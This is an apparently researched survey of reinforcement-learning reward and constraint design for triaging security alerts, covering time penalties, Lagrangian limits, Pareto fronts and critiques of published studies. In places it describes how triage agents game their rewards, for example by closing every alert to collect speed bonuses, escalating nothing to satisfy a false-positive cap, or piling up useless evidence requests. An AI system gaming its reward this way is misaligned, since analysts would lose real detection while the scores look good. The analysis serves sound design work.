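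For the reward, each site gets a score of 1 if its backlog is normal and 0 if the backlog has reached the site's limit. The reward is the sum of the scores minus the difference between every pair of scores. With three sites, this simplifies to

reward = 3 × (worst score) + (middle score) − (best score)

Because of the minus sign, the reward rises when the best site gets worse. The agent earns 0 when two sites are healthy and one is at its limit, the same as when all three are at their limits. The harm is limited because the agent can only move alerts, not create them, but this reward still measures fairness between sites more than total delay.

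In the two-week run that the paper reports in most detail, seven disruptions produced more alerts than the sites could handle. All three sites exceeded their limits under a rule based on SOC managers' current practice, and also under a simpler method that equalised queue lengths. Two sites exceeded their limits under a better load balancer, which took each site's limits into account. The learned policy moved smaller batches more often, so delays rose at all three sites together and approached the limits only near the end.

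Neither staffing reward has a term for whether the analysts' verdicts are right. A reward based on backlog can also favour clearing today's alerts over preventing future false alarms. During a surge, before a site sends alerts elsewhere, its analysts give up the 20% of their time reserved for training, writing reports and updating detection signatures, which leaves less time for the signature improvements that reduce false alarms.

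*Risk-sensitive decision-making in security operations center alert escalation under resource constraints* (Kovtun, Huralnyk and colleagues, 2026) models alert verdicts and the alert queue together. Its agent tracks the queue length, whether deep analysis is available, and the probability of an attack. It chooses between a shallow check, deep analysis and waiting for more evidence. The queue penalty grows faster than the queue itself, and separate penalties apply to deep analysis, waiting, and not analysing a likely attack deeply. Training also gives extra weight to runs with very high penalties, because a SOC that copes on average can still be overwhelmed during a surge.

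This extra weight cut the 99th-percentile backlog from 128 events to 102 on one of two public intrusion datasets, and by 18.6% on the other. But the simulated SOC handles up to 52 events a second, so the result applies more to automated analysis than to analysis by people.

### What a lookup is worth

Within a single investigation, a time term in the reward penalizes the agent for gathering more evidence. *Transferable Cost-Aware Security Policy Implementation for Malware Detection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents an agent that examines suspicious files. At each step, the agent either runs another malware detector, with a penalty based on the detector's running time, or gives a verdict.

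Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 20 for a missed attack, 1 for an unnecessary escalation, 0 for a correct verdict, and λ for each minute of investigation. An alert has a 4% chance of being real. Closing it now has an expected penalty of 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 and escalating it has an expected penalty of 0.96 × 1 = 0.96, so the agent would close it.

A ten-minute lookup flags 90% of real attacks and 10% of harmless alerts. If the agent escalates flagged alerts and closes the rest, the expected cost has two parts:

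- harmless alerts flagged: 0.96 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.096
- attacks not flagged: 0.04 × 0.10 × 20 = 0.08

The total is 0.176, an improvement of 0.624. The lookup is worth making only if 10λ is less than 0.624, so the agent skips it once λ exceeds 0.0624. The same calculation for other alerts, with an equally accurate lookup, gives the order in which they lose scrutiny as λ grows:

| Chance of attack | Lookup time | Improvement | Skipped when λ exceeds | Verdict without the lookup |
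|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 minutes | 0.030 | 0.0030 | escalate |
| 1% | 10 minutes | 0.081 | 0.0081 | close |
| 4% | 60 minutes | 0.624 | 0.0104 | close |
| 4% | 10 minutes | 0.624 | 0.0624 | close |

As the time penalty λ rises, the agent first stops running the lookup on the 30% alert, which does little harm because an analyst will see that alert anyway. The 1% alerts are next. A group of 1,000 of them contains ten attacks, and the lookup would flag nine. Once λ passes 0.0081, the agent closes the whole group without a lookup and catches none of the attacks, so a tiny change in the time penalty can remove all scrutiny from a large class of alerts.

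The penalty for each minute also depends on whether an analyst or a machine spends it. If an unnecessary escalation takes an analyst ten minutes and carries a penalty of 1, the penalty for an analyst's minute is 0.1. At that rate, none of the lookups in the table is worth making. They are worth making only because a machine's minute is much less valuable, so a reward should penalize the two separately.

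### Where a flat time charge goes wrong

There is a good case for including some penalty for time in the reward. Attackers make progress while alerts wait, and an hour spent on one alert isn't available for others. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021), which models how an operator divides attention between alerts, finds that the loss from omitted alerts can outweigh the gain from inspecting others in detail. If all missed attacks are equally harmful, an agent should prefer six ten-minute lookups to one hour-long lookup when each lookup brings the same improvement.

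Penalizing time discourages the agent from investigating slow cases, which are more likely to be the important ones. In the table, a λ of 0.02 leads the agent to check one 4% alert and close the other unexamined, only because the second takes an hour. In the field study of junior analysts, successful attacks typically took twice as many actions to investigate as other alerts, so a fixed penalty per action would have doubled the total penalty for investigating them.

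Malware scanning shows the same pattern. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Multi-Objective Scheduling With Varying Queue Sizes*, Birman, Ido and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to order a queue of files to minimise the average time to a verdict. With 100 files, the average was 115.5 seconds, compared with 374.9 for first come, first served. The agent achieved this partly by identifying difficult files early and moving them to the back. Birman and colleagues also note that benign files usually need less analysis than malicious ones. Scanning harmless files before malware therefore improves the average.

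A quick verdict does not always save work. In the simulation by Kovtun and colleagues, waiting for more evidence instead of escalating at once cut false escalations from 7.2% to 5.0% on one dataset and from 9.4% to 6.6% on the other. The average backlog also fell, by 6.5% and 8.1%, while the agent was still gathering evidence. A reward term that penalised every minute before a verdict would have discouraged waiting.

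### Better ways to charge for time

One remedy is to make the penalty for delay depend on severity. Suppose a routine policy alert takes 5 minutes to examine and a suspicious server login takes 40. If the penalty is 1 per minute of delay for both, the routine alert should go first, because it holds up the login alert for only 5 minutes. If the penalty for the login alert is 20 per minute, putting the routine alert first gives a penalty of 5 × 20 = 100, while putting the login alert first gives 40 × 1 = 40, so the login alert should go first. In general, the alert with the higher penalty per minute of delay, divided by the time it takes to examine, should go first.

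This depends on a reasonable estimate of severity before anyone has investigated, and tools' severity labels are a weak guide. The delay penalty for a real attack also has to keep growing until the attack is contained. If the penalty stops at the verdict, closing the alert becomes the easiest way to end it.

A fixed time budget avoids having to choose λ. With 80 minutes for the four alerts in the table, an agent would do every lookup except the one for the 30% alert, which goes to an analyst regardless. With 20 minutes, it would do the quick lookups for the 4% and 1% alerts. In effect, λ rises when the SOC is busy and falls to zero when there is time to spare, as the queue formula suggests. The budget has to cover a whole shift, because a limit of 30 minutes per alert would rule out the hour-long lookup even on a quiet night. Some systems that learn when to ask an analyst also work within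 a budget of analyst time.

If an agent gets a speed bonus only for correct verdicts, it can still collect nearly every bonus by closing all alerts immediately, because attacks are rare. Giving the bonus only when the agent escalates a real attack removes this problem, but such attacks are so rare that the agent gets little to learn from.

The opposite design charges for time only when the verdict is wrong. Birman and colleagues reproduce results for five rewards from an earlier malware agent, all with a penalty for errors that grows with the time spent:

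| Reward for a correct verdict | Penalty for an error | Accuracy | Mean time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| grows with time | grows with time | 96.9% | 48.6 s |
| grows with time | ten times as large | 96.8% | 48.4 s |
| 1 | grows with time | 96.2% | 10.5 s |
| 10 | grows with time | 95.4% | 3.7 s |
| 100 | grows with time | 91.2% | 0.7 s |

Moving from the first reward to the third cut the time by 78% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, which is worthwhile if the lost accuracy isn't mostly missed malware. The last row is strange because raising the reward for being right should make an agent more careful, yet it became hasty. Under that reward, the third agent would earn about 96 points per file before penalties and the fifth about 91. Penalties on the third agent's few errors would have to average more than 130 points for the fifth agent to score higher.

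So training probably did not find the best policy for its own reward. Discounting is one possible reason, because it acts as a time penalty that grows with the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, delaying a 100-point reward by one step lowers its value by 10 points, more than the extra accuracy is worth.

Birman and colleagues warn that an agent with one reward for both accuracy and speed may analyse files less thoroughly when a backlog builds up. To prevent this in their queue system, they first trained an agent to examine single files, then froze it and trained a second agent only to choose which file gets the next step. Every file therefore gets the same scrutiny wherever it stands in the queue.

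For triage, this separation looks like the best starting point if the ordering agent's reward uses severity-dependent delay instead of the plain average. It can't help when arrivals exceed capacity for days, because some alerts will go unexamined whatever their order. The SOC then has to pay for more analyst hours or accept more unread alerts, and a manager should make that choice openly instead of leaving it to a weight in the reward.

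## Limits on errors instead of weights

A manager who has to balance analyst hours against unread alerts is more likely to think in limits than in weights, such as at most 400 false positives a day or at most one missed attack in ten. Constrained reinforcement learning takes these limits as input, and the training algorithm sets the weights.

### Maximising within a bound

Reinforcement learning researchers describe a problem's states, actions, rewards and transitions between states as a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs, each with a limit:

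maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is its expected total reward, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. In triage, the reward could be 1 for each attack escalated, the cost could be 1 for each harmless alert escalated, and d could be the number of false positives that analysts can handle in a day.

The limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet it overall and still exceed it on some days. A rule that must hold every time needs a different mechanism. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers action masks, which remove forbidden actions from the agent's choices. For instance, a mask could stop the agent from closing any alert from the server that stores the organisation's passwords.

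Suppose the SOC from the earlier examples, with 10,000 alerts a day and 50 real attacks, has an agent that can sort alerts into four groups but can't tell apart the alerts within a group.

| Group | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Harmless alerts per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 180 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 392 | 49 |
| D | 2 | 9,358 | 4,679 |

With a limit of 396 false positives a day, the best policy escalates all of A and B and a random half of C. It uses the whole allowance and catches 44 attacks on average.

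When each alert is a separate decision, as here, this is an old problem in statistics. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) describes it as minimising one kind of error while keeping the other below a bound. A SOC with labelled alerts can solve it by training a classifier and adjusting the threshold until false positives are within the limit. The full CMDP is useful when decisions affect each other, for instance through the queue.

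### The multiplier as a self-adjusting weight

The usual way to train an agent under a limit is to fold the cost into the reward. The combined objective, called the Lagrangian, is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which can't be negative, is the penalty for each unit of cost. For a given λ, the agent trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, using PPO or any other standard algorithm. The training program then compares the actual cost with the limit and adjusts the penalty:

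new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it has room to spare.

In the example, escalating an alert that has probability p of being real has an expected reward of p − λ(1 − p), so the agent escalates when p is above λ/(1 + λ). This is the earlier threshold formula with a payoff of +1 for a catch, −λ for a false positive and 0 for any closure. A limit therefore also sets a threshold, but the algorithm has to find that threshold.

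Suppose λ starts at 0.03 and η is 0.00005. The threshold is 2.9%, so the agent escalates groups A and B and raises 200 false positives, 196 below the limit. The update lowers λ to 0.0202 and the threshold to just under 2%. Real attacks make up 2% of group C, so the agent now escalates all of C as well and raises 592 false positives, 196 above the limit. The next update returns λ to 0.03, and the agent alternates between the two policies forever.

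Averaged over time, alternating between the two policies is as good as the best policy, with 396 false positives and 44 attacks caught. But half of the rounds exceed the limit by about 50%, and training will end with only one of the two policies to deploy. A smaller η keeps λ closer to the tipping point of 1/49, but the policies still alternate.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that this gap between the average and the final policy is a general feature of the method. Under mild assumptions, an agent that keeps updating λ meets its limits in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward, but the policy at any one moment may do neither. In the paper's example, an agent moving between three places must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them and as much time as possible in the third. No fixed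 weighting of the three rewards reliably produces the right behaviour, because at best the right policy ties with wrong ones.

They solve this by giving the policy λ as an input and continuing to update λ after deployment. A triage agent built this way would escalate more sparingly after a day with too many false positives. The SOC could calculate the daily cost from its analysts' verdicts on the escalated alerts.

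Other researchers have tried to reduce the swings during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, added two terms to the update, one for how far the constrained quantity currently exceeds its limit and one for how fast it is rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and tests the method only in simulation.

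Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the basic update with Stooke's version on eight simulated robot tasks. Neither was consistently better, and the ranking depended on how tight the limit was. They also note that automatic updates don't guarantee that the agent stays within its limit. A SOC should therefore measure false positives for the exact policy it plans to deploy, not the average over training.

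### Fixed weights and Pareto fronts

If training only finds a weight, a designer could also set that weight by hand. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) show that if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare, maximising the Lagrangian over policies and then minimising the result over λ gives exactly the best reward achievable within the limits. Weights and limits therefore lead to the same set of compromises. Paternain and colleagues prefer limits because limits are often much easier to specify. A manager can name an acceptable number of false positives, but would struggle to say that one false positive is worth 1/49 of a caught attack.

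The two approaches differ more when the alert stream changes. Suppose group C doubles overnight, to 16 attacks and 784 harmless alerts. An agent with λ fixed at 0.0202 would escalate the whole group, so false positives would rise from 592 to 984 and the agent would miss two of the 58 attacks. An agent limited to 396 false positives could escalate only a quarter of the group and would miss 14 attacks. A fixed weight makes sense if the SOC can call in more analysts; otherwise, a limit does.

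A third approach puts off the choice until after training. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. In the original example, the front includes policies that catch 20 attacks with 20 false positives, 40 with 200, 48 with 592, and all 50 with 9,950. A manager can then choose a policy knowing that catching the last two attacks adds 9,358 false positives.

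*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) describes MORL/D, a framework that approximates the front by splitting the problem into many single-objective problems with different weights. Spoor and colleagues mapped the front for their robot tasks in a similar way, using 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. The reward lost by tightening the limit varied greatly, even within one task, so choosing a limit without first mapping the front can lose more reward than necessary.

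The method has also worked in simulated network defence. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024) trained agents that could restore infected machines from backup, which removes the attacker but also stops services that people are using. They trained 11 policies, raising the weight on user access from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

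| Weight on access | Penalty for attacks and repairs | User access score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 687 | 2,360 |
| 0.6 | 1,159 | 4,817 |
| 1 | 4,577 | 5,498 |

The middle policy doubled user access with a modest increase in the penalty. Going further added 14% more access but roughly quadrupled the penalty. Someone choosing a single weight in advance could not have known where that turning point was.

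Training a separate policy for each weight takes much more computation as the number of objectives grows. O'Driscoll and colleagues also tried a single network that takes the desired scores as an input, which would let an operator change priorities immediately. It mostly behaved the same whatever scores they requested. They suggest that the simulation was too random for the network to tell whether good results came from its actions or from chance. A SOC's alert stream is about as random.

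Weighted sums can also miss good policies that lie in a dent in the front, so some designers use Chebyshev scaling, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result. Paternain and colleagues' proof removes the dents by mixing policies at random, as the best policy did with half of group C. Dents therefore matter in practice if a SOC will not accept an agent that escalates one alert and closes an identical one.

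### Limiting false positives or limiting misses

A SOC can check a limit on false positives from its own records, provided that analysts examine every escalation. The limit can apply to the number of harmless escalations or to their share of all escalations. A cap κ on the share, FP/(FP + TP) ≤ κ, fits the CMDP form once it is rewritten as

(1 − κ)·FP − κ·TP ≤ 0

If at most 10% of escalations may be harmless, each harmless escalation adds 0.9 to the constraint total and each real one subtracts 0.1, so a policy must escalate at least nine real attacks for every false positive. None of the four groups in the example comes close to that ratio, so the only policy that meets the cap escalates nothing and misses all 50 attacks.

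Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, analyses this weakness for a system that either names the attack technique behind an alert or passes the alert to an analyst. The rate of wrong automatic verdicts equals the share of alerts the system handles times its error rate on those alerts, so a system that passes every alert to an analyst has a rate of zero. Li saw this happen in one training run, but it didn't recur in 20 retrainings.

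Li fixes this by also requiring a minimum amount of automation. If at most 5% of all alerts may get a wrong automatic verdict and at least 50% must get an automatic verdict, then at least 45% get a correct one, and at most one automatic verdict in ten is wrong. Doing nothing is worse in triage under a benign-share cap because it closes the alert, whereas in Li's system it wastes analysts' time but a person still sees the alert. The equivalent safeguard for triage is to make the agent fill the available analyst slots and to compare policies by how many attacks they find.

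A limit on misses is closer to what a SOC wants, and the agent can't meet it by closing every alert. But it can require more work than the analysts can do. To catch 45 of the 50 attacks, the agent would have to escalate groups A and B and 250 alerts from group C, a total of 490, while six analysts can examine 288. The agent also can't reach 90% recall within the limit of 396 false positives, because the best policy within that limit reaches 88%. When the limits can't be met, λ keeps growing and never converges. This is a useful warning that the SOC needs more staff or better detection, because no choice of weights will meet the limits.

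The larger problem is that analysts can't tell from the examined alerts alone whether the system meets a recall limit. In the earlier example, they find 45 real attacks among 543 escalated alerts. Their records would be the same whether the 9,457 closed alerts contained five more attacks, which would make recall 90%, or 100 more, which would make it 31%.

Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the term to 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues. It also notes that medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test.

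The missing labels can also disable the limit during training. If the training program counts every closed alert as harmless, it records no misses. The multiplier for misses then falls to zero, and nothing discourages the agent from closing more alerts. A SOC can avoid this by having analysts check a random sample of closed alerts, much as *PinSieve* (2026) does for items that an automated content-review system has passed.

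A limit on misses is workable when all alerts are labelled. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) sets a 5% limit on the share of genuine intensive-care alarms that a system may silence, and tests candidate policies on labelled alarms with a correction for the number of candidates. The limit held in most trials, and the system silenced 1.5% of genuine alarms. However, with a long list of candidates, the correction made the test so strict that only 1 of 15 trials produced a certified policy, compared with 8 after the researchers narrowed the list on separate data. REFINE's requirement of full recall also depends on labelled test data.

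### A benign-share cap on production alerts

Ghifiardi and Rachman provide the most direct test of a limit on real SOC alerts. They trained three models on data from an Indonesian telecommunications operator, drawn from 559,792 events over 270 days. They tested the models on the 74,909 labelled alerts from the next 90 days, of which 37,205 were threats. The limit capped the share of escalations that were benign at 10%, 30% or 50%.

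One model was the PPO policy that takes 128-number summaries as input and whose reward is 0.6 × coverage + 0.2 × speed + 0.2 × false positives. Its training ran in two stages, first with a reward that used the SIEM's own alert category, then with a yes-or-no reward meant to discourage escalating benign alerts. The other two models, the isolation forest and an autoencoder, were anomaly detectors that used seven hand-picked fields, including the SIEM category and the hour. The autoencoder learns to reproduce benign alerts and flags any alert it reproduces badly.

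Ghifiardi and Rachman call the problem a CMDP, but they did not use the cap in training. They trained PPO with fixed reward weights and no multiplier to adjust them. The cap was applied only afterwards, when a selection program picked the model with the lowest benign share. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether training under a limit works better than training with a fixed weighted sum.

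The main results rank groups of identical alerts, which the paper calls clusters.

| Model | Benign share, top 32 clusters | Benign share, top 10,487 alerts | AUC, single alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.488 |
| Autoencoder | 0.007 | 0.137 | 0.715 |
| Isolation forest | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.713 |

PPO's benign share, measured by cluster, stayed at zero up to about 299 clusters, although only 49.7% of its "malicious" verdicts on single alerts were correct.

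Even if the cluster result is correct, a policy can score perfectly on the cap and still miss most threats. The 299 clusters contain about 11,000 alerts. If all of these were threats, PPO still caught at most 30% of the 37,205 threats and left more than 26,000 unselected. At the main setting of 32 clusters, recall is at most about 10%.

### Which of the two results to believe

The cluster result is probably wrong. Ghifiardi and Rachman attribute the poor single-alert figures to ties, since alerts with the same score have no natural order. But if every alert in a cluster has the same score and the best 299 clusters contain only threats, then nearly all of the 10,487 highest-scoring alerts should be threats, rather than only half, however the ties are ordered.

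The alerts they selected for a later study of analyst agreement provide a more direct check. That study used decks of alerts drawn from the models' top clusters, and the paper gives the true share of threats in each:

| Source of the deck | Alerts | Benign share reported for the clusters | Threats in the deck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 55 isolation forest clusters | 826 | 0 | 37.7% |
| Top 32 PPO clusters, minus the first deck | 3,027 | 0 | 43.3% |
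| Clusters selected by both | 149 | 0 | 39.6% |

All three decks had a lower share of threats than the full test set, and each would fail even the loosest cap of 50%. The clusters therefore can't have contained only threats, because removing some alerts from them would still have left every deck with 100% threats.

The single-alert figures, however, are consistent with each other. Of PPO's 10,487 selections, the isolation forest also selected 2,031, all of which were threats. The autoencoder also selected another 1,682, of which 74% were threats. Of the remaining 6,774, 28.6% were threats. That makes about 5,213 threats in total, or 49.7% of PPO's selections, which matches the reported precision.

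The corrections listed at the end of the paper add to the doubt. In an earlier draft, Ghifiardi and Rachman reported PPO's benign share by cluster as about 0.5 and called PPO infeasible under every cap. They say the share changed to 0.000 because they fixed a reversed sign in the isolation forest's scores, but that error could not have affected PPO.

Ghifiardi and Rachman also argue that the models complement each other because they select almost entirely different clusters, so one model may catch an attacker who evades another. Low overlap is only useful if each model's own selections are good. They describe the alerts that only PPO selected as a distinct kind of threat and claim that 28.6% is better than random selection, but half of the alerts in the test set are threats, so random selection would score about 50%.

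### An ablation that changed the inputs

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Ghifiardi and Rachman retrained PPO as an ablation and concluded that the reward design, rather than the choice of features, caused its low benign share. But the retrained agent took six of the hand-picked fields (all except the SIEM category) as input instead of the 128-number summary, so the experiment changed the inputs it was supposed to hold fixed.

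The reported numbers don't support the conclusion either. The paper defines the benign share as 1 minus precision, so the retrained agent's average precision of 0.716 implies a share of 0.284. The paper instead gives 0.079 and calls it an 84% degradation. A percentage increase from zero is undefined, but 0.079 is 84% lower than 0.503, PPO's original benign share by single alert. That is a large improvement on that measure, and even 0.284 would be a 44% drop.

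Read this way, the ablation is the paper's most encouraging result for reinforcement learning. With six simple fields, PPO's AUC rose from 0.488 to 0.752. On the same fields, the isolation forest scored 0.407 and the autoencoder 0.432, both worse than chance. But unlike the detectors, PPO learned from a reward, and its first training stage may have reintroduced the missing SIEM category through that reward. The right comparison would be a supervised classifier with the same six fields, which the paper doesn't include.

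The 128-number summary appears to have been the main problem. When the isolation forest and the autoencoder used it, they also fell to near chance, with AUCs of 0.510 and 0.504. The study credibly shows that none of the three methods got much from the summary and that the anomaly detectors depended heavily on the SIEM category. The isolation forest's single-alert ranking is also reasonably credible. About 96% of its top 10,487 alerts were threats, a recall of about 27%. The claim that PPO met a strict cap with no false positives should be set aside until someone reproduces it.

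### Many policies, and a second organisation

Ghifiardi and Rachman also tried a multi-objective version, using MORL/D with 21 sets of weights and Chebyshev scaling, and trained it for 500,000 steps. With the 128-number summary of single alerts, none of the 11 policies on the resulting front met the 10% cap, and with a cluster-level summary, none of the 13 did. With a compact state based on the hand-picked fields, 9 of 12 met it. Over five training runs, the compact version produced about 13 policies per run, and 92% of them met the cap.

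Hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible results a front dominates, was only 2% larger than for the three original models combined. These results also use the doubtful cluster measure, so they are weak evidence that the policies would keep false positives low in practice. The difference between the inputs is more believable, since it matches what happened to the anomaly detectors.

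The two anomaly detectors also failed when Ghifiardi and Rachman applied them, without retraining, to 237,783 alerts from an Indonesian government health agency. The isolation forest's AUC fell from 0.713 to 0.468, and the autoencoder's fell to 0.473. Of the 33,289 alerts each detector ranked highest, 61.4% were threats for the isolation forest and 63.0% for the autoencoder, compared with 66.4% of all the agency's alerts, so the SOC would have done better by choosing alerts at random. They did not test PPO on these alerts.

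The agency used a different SIEM, which didn't export the same fields. Ghifiardi and Rachman substituted its severity score for the alert category and its credibility score for the direction of traffic, though these scores have little in common with the fields they replaced. A model can't be expected to work after such a substitution, so the test result reflects the incompatible data more than the anomaly detection. They propose agreeing on common field definitions and retraining on 30 days of the second organisation's labelled alerts.

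The monthly results also show that a model can meet the 30% cap on the benign share while doing worse than random selection. In November 2025, 80.5% of the agency's alerts were threats, so random selection would have had a benign share of 19.5%. The isolation forest's share was 26.8%, which still meets the cap. By January, threats had fallen to 55.5% of alerts and the isolation forest's benign share had risen to 49.3%. A fixed cap therefore needs a comparison with random selection from the same month's alerts. Without one, a SOC may credit a model for a low benign share that is due only to a high rate of attacks.

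## How analysts' decisions become a training signal

Every reward and limit described so far depends on someone having decided which alerts were real attacks. That person is usually an analyst working through a queue, who records decisions in order to close tickets, not to train a program.

Researchers use "learning from feedback" for at least four different procedures:

- **Reinforcement learning:** the program makes a decision, receives a number that depends on the analyst's response, and changes its policy to earn more. L2DHF, for example, learns in this way when to ask an analyst.
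- **Imitation learning:** the program copies analysts' behaviour from records of it, whether or not that behaviour worked.
- **Supervised retraining:** engineers fit a classifier to past alerts, with the analysts' decisions as labels.
- **Edits to written instructions:** a language model's weights stay fixed, and only the text that instructs it how to triage changes.

Programs trained to imitate analysts' decisions also reproduce their mistakes. Reinforcement learning can find a better policy than the analysts follow, but only if the reward measures something other than agreement with them.

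### Verdicts and corrected priorities

In the simplest form of feedback, an analyst investigates an alert and marks it malicious or benign. This verdict becomes a training label for a classifier or, through a payoff table, a reward. The verdict doesn't include how sure the analyst was or which evidence decided it, so a guess at the end of a shift counts as much as a conclusion backed by forensic work.

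A corrected priority contains more information. Domingues (2025), in *Automatic Classification of Security Alerts in SOC*, describes one of the few live trials of reinforcement learning from such corrections, at the company ArtResilia. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, predicted each new ticket's priority and category. A PPO agent then adjusted the predictions. When an analyst closed the ticket, the system compared the analyst's final values with the predictions and calculated

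reward = F − α × (priority wrong) − β × (category wrong)

Each bracket is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and α and β are weights. F is positive if the agent correctly judged whether the alert was a false positive, and negative otherwise.

This reward discards most of the correction. If the agent predicts the lowest priority and the analyst changes it to the highest, the agent learns only that its choice was wrong. It would receive the same penalty for being one level off. A classifier could learn directly from the corrected value.

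Over 15 days and 519 alerts, the system got 47% of priorities and 41% of categories right, and its recall on top-priority tickets was 13%. Daily accuracy fell slightly over the trial. Domingues blames the trial's short length, but inconsistent labels also disrupted training. In the last four days, 79 of the 212 logged training tasks failed because of stray spaces, different capitalisation or unfamiliar category names. The trial didn't run the random forest alone for comparison, so it can't show whether the PPO agent helped or hurt.

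The random forest had scored 90% on both tasks offline, but that figure is probably inflated. Domingues duplicated alerts from rare categories before splitting the data, so copies of one alert could appear in both the training and test sets. For the category "Vulnerable", recall fell from 0.99 offline to zero in the live trial.

### Escalations and closures

Analysts also produce feedback through their routine handling of alerts. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at Sophos, a security company that runs a SOC for many customers. Its analysts add alerts that deserve attention to an investigation, and every other alert gets the label "benign" by default. AACT is a supervised classifier that predicts how likely an analyst is to investigate an alert, and it closes the alert if that probability is low.

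Its main inputs are running counts of what analysts did with similar alerts. They include the share investigated over the past 1, 7 and 30 days, for the alert's type and for the users and machines involved. The counts are at most five minutes old. If analysts start investigating alerts from one laptop, the next alert from that laptop gets a higher score without retraining.

Turcotte and colleagues started with six months of alerts, 1.2 million in total, for their training data. They removed the 728,834 that AACT had closed so that the model wouldn't learn from its own decisions. Analysts had investigated 161,886 of the remaining 474,034.

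In live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues estimated a false-negative rate of 1.36% by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. If analysts would have investigated about 13% of the live alerts, as in the original data, that rate means roughly 5,700 wrong closures. In all but two cases, however, the same security event also raised other alerts that AACT handled correctly, and analysts' labelling mistakes caused both exceptions.

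This is much stronger evidence than a test on archived alerts, but the 1.36% has two limitations. The sample gave every alert type equal weight, however common it was, and the paper doesn't describe correcting for this. The rate also measures disagreement with analysts, so a real attack that an analyst would also have closed doesn't count as a miss.

A closure also doesn't show whether the alert was a false positive, a failed attack or one that nobody had time for. In the field study of junior analysts, the SOC normally dismissed failed attacks on internet-facing machines. A model trained on such closures can help save analysts time because it learns which alerts they don't pursue, but it doesn't learn which alerts are harmless.

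Much of the signal is in how often each alert type has recently been malicious. On a public dataset, AACT removed 95% of all alerts and missed 9.0% of the malicious ones. A simple rule that used only this frequency missed 12.4% for the same reduction.

### Which evidence analysts request

An investigation log can also record which evidence an analyst opened and in what order. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to copy these choices and suggest evidence for new alerts.

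Reinforcement learning agents were trained to stand in for real analysts, whose records were not available. Each agent received a network event from a public dataset, requested groups of measurements such as packet counts or payload information, and decided when to classify the event. A correct, confident classification earned a bonus of 10, and a correct but less confident one earned 5. Each request subtracted 0.02 from the reward, but requesting a new kind of evidence added 0.2. An agent therefore gained 0.18 by requesting a new kind of evidence, even if it was useless, which may be why the agents took about nine actions per alert. The junior analysts in the field study typically took four.

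ContextBuddy learned from these agents through generative adversarial imitation learning. One network learns to distinguish the agents' sequences of requests from ContextBuddy's, and ContextBuddy receives a reward when the network classifies its sequences as the agents'. The training uses reinforcement learning, but the reward measures how closely ContextBuddy's requests resemble the agents', not whether verdicts are correct.

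Singh and colleagues then tested the assistant on 13 people, only one of whom had ever used an intrusion detection system. When participants saw all the measurements, they classified 65.4% of alerts correctly and took 187 seconds per alert. When they saw only ContextBuddy's selection, they classified 86.5% correctly and took 142 seconds per alert.

That is 45 correct answers out of 52 instead of 34. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers concerned harmless events that a classifier had wrongly flagged, and the two conditions together included only two such events. The study did not test a short list chosen at random, so participants may have benefited from seeing fewer measurements, whichever ones they were. When participants could switch between the selection and the full list, accuracy fell back to 65.4%. Fatigue may have contributed, since this round always came last.

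The experiment shows that a program can copy how other programs choose evidence. Real logs would be harder to learn from, because analysts open some pages out of habit or because the tool displays them first. A log of clicks doesn't distinguish these pages from the lookup that settled the case, so a program trained to imitate analysts copies all of them.

### Comparisons and written reasons

Analysts could also compare alerts, by choosing which of two deserves attention first. The standard way to learn from such choices is to give each alert a score s and to model the probability that an analyst prefers alert A to alert B as

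1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Analysts have an 88% chance of preferring an option that scores 2 points higher than another. Training adjusts the scores to fit their choices, and the scores can then serve as a reward.

Adding 5 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons produce a ranking but no threshold. On a quiet day, the top-ranked alert may still be harmless. A ranking is enough for analysts who work down a queue until their time runs out, but a system that closes alerts also needs some verdicts.

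Analysts' written reasons could supply information that a verdict leaves out, if those reasons were accurate. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC to decide whether each alarm in six real cases was true or false and to explain why in their own words. The analysts decided correctly in 83% of answers, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause.

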